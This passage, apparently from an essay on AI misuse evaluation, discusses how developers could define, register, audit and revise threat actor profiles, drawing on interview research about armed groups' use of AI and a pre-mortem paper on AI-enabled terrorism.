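| They mainly want propaganda | Help with planning, equipment and security | Test practical help as well as persuasion |
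| AI skill belongs to individuals | Specialist units that trained others | List the group's teachers separately from each member's skill |

The last change affects trial design. A fighter who can only type or speak a question into a chatbot belongs in the lowest of Zhang's tiers for AI skill. But if a trained colleague can show that fighter what to ask, a participant working alone represents the fighter poorly. Evaluators could compare beginners who work alone with beginners who can ask an experienced user for help, keeping everything else the same.

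Juelich's evidence is much stronger on adoption than on uplift. The former members could describe what they used, but it is harder for them to know whether an attack would have failed without it. The factions also had help from foreign trainers, who may be partly responsible for any improvements. People who have left an armed group may also remember selectively or say what they think an interviewer wants to hear.

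Few researchers could check Juelich's findings soon. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says that it is hard to get people to talk about the subject and that she had worked on the case for almost a decade. Her interviews are enough to refute the assumption that no organised group would bother to use AI, but they describe one movement and shouldn't set the assumptions for every terrorist group, least of all for small cells with no units or training.

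They also concern conventional violence, which AI laboratories do relatively little about, according to an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026). That may be changing, since Anthropic's September report describes new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### Making a profile that events can contradict

A threat actor profile is more useful if it includes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. "Moderately skilled actors may misuse the model" doesn't, because it will remain true whatever happens.

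*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) takes this approach to terrorism. The paper, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack (cyber, biological or chemical) might occur, and with two hypothetical scenarios. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so evaluators shouldn't count it as independent support for her interviews.

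The focus on mistakes is useful for defining actors, because different mistakes would matter to different people. Evaluators could draw out the assumptions like this:

- If a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, an attacker may need persistence but little technical skill.
- If a distributor offers a copy without safeguards, an attacker may not need to know how to remove them.
- If a government misses a warning or leaves a dangerous material easy to buy, an attacker may succeed with only modest help from AI.

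A prediction about the first major attack can be tested only once, and perhaps too late. A lone attacker would contradict a prediction that a group would be responsible, but wouldn't show that most dangerous actors work alone. Evaluators can learn sooner by making predictions about smaller incidents that happen often.

For example, a developer might predict that 80 per cent of people who use its model to steal files from small companies have never worked as hackers. It then investigates the next 20 confirmed cases and finds that this is true of only 10. If the prediction were right and the cases were a random sample, a result that low would occur about three times in 1,000. Either the profile is wrong or the developer's methods are better at catching professionals. The developer should find out which before changing the profile.

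### Registering and auditing profiles

A developer that can rewrite a profile after seeing the evidence can make any prediction look good. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes a public registry to prevent this. Zhang's proposal would work as follows:

1. The developer uses all six attributes to describe the actors in its safety policy.
2. It files the profile, with a date, before anyone knows the results of the test.
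3. When it releases the model, it explains how the test dealt with each attribute.
4. An outside body checks that the policy covers the attributes and that the test followed the profile.
5. The registry publishes the profiles and results, without dangerous details, and shows which tiers nobody has tested.

Zhang models the audits on ISO 9001, a standard for how organisations manage quality. ISO 9001 auditors visit a certified organisation in each of the first two years and reassess it in the third. Under Zhang's proposal, auditors would instead review the policy whenever the developer changes its description of threat actors, and review the tests whenever it releases a frontier model.

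He argues that this prevents a test from drifting from its profile. But attackers can change while the policy stays the same. If a developer never edited its profile, it would never trigger another review of it, even if scaffolding that once distinguished elite spies became free to download. So the auditors also need a fixed date for reviewing the profile.

Auditors also need to judge whether the profile describes the right actor. Under Zhang's scheme, a developer could test carefully against the wrong attacker and still pass, because the test would match the written profile. Auditors could prevent some of these errors by comparing profiles with recent misuse cases, including confidential ones from several companies.

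The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to a registry than to publishing one profile, because a list of every tier that no company has tested could reveal the industry's weak spots. The auditors could keep the full list private and publish only broad categories. Each developer could still file its full profile with them in advance, so the auditors would know if it changed.

The cost of an audit depends on how thorough it is. If two auditors each spend two weeks on a release at $200 an hour, the audit costs $32,000, and a developer with six releases a year pays $192,000. That is affordable compared with the trial of IT professionals, which could cost $1.6 million, but it is a heavy burden for a small company that runs only automated tests. A cheaper system could require a filing for every model and a full audit only where a mistake could kill many people.

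A registry could also keep a bad definition in use, because developers may stick with a profile they know is outdated to keep results comparable or avoid another audit. To prevent this, developers should commit to a profile for only one test at a time. Suppose a developer registers a profile of people who use an ordinary chatbot, then learns halfway through the trial that most attackers have switched to ready-made agents. It should finish the trial as registered, report the result for chatbot users and register a new profile for the next trial. If it has to change the current trial, it should publish the date, the reason and the results before and after the change.

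A revision to the definition needs the most scrutiny when it would reverse a verdict. The developer should then publish the verdict under both the old and new definitions, so readers can tell whether it changed because of the model's abilities or the wording.

### When to revise a profile

These events should prompt a review, though the review may conclude that the profile is still right.

| Event | What to check |
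|---|---|
| A model completes alone a task that the profile assigns to a person | Whether less skilled people now belong in the test |
| Investigators document an actor outside every profile | Whether to add a profile or record the actor as untested |
| A sign of skill becomes common among ordinary users | Whether the tier still separates different actors |
| Attackers gain a new way to reach AI, such as stolen keys or a downloadable model | Access, token budget and safeguards |
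| A group starts teaching its members to use AI | Skill, training and whether participants should work alone |
| A comparison group does much better or worse than expected | Prior skill, available tools and the difficulty of the task |
| New safeguards push users to another model or service | Whether the profile assumes that the attacker uses only one |
| A registered prediction fails | The profile and the way investigators find cases |
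| Six months pass without any of these events | Whether anyone has been looking |

Evaluators shouldn't change a profile only because more accounts were banned, since the developer may have improved its detection. They also shouldn't replace an existing actor with one from a single alarming case in the news. They can add the new actor straight away and keep the old profile until they have evidence that its actor no longer matters.
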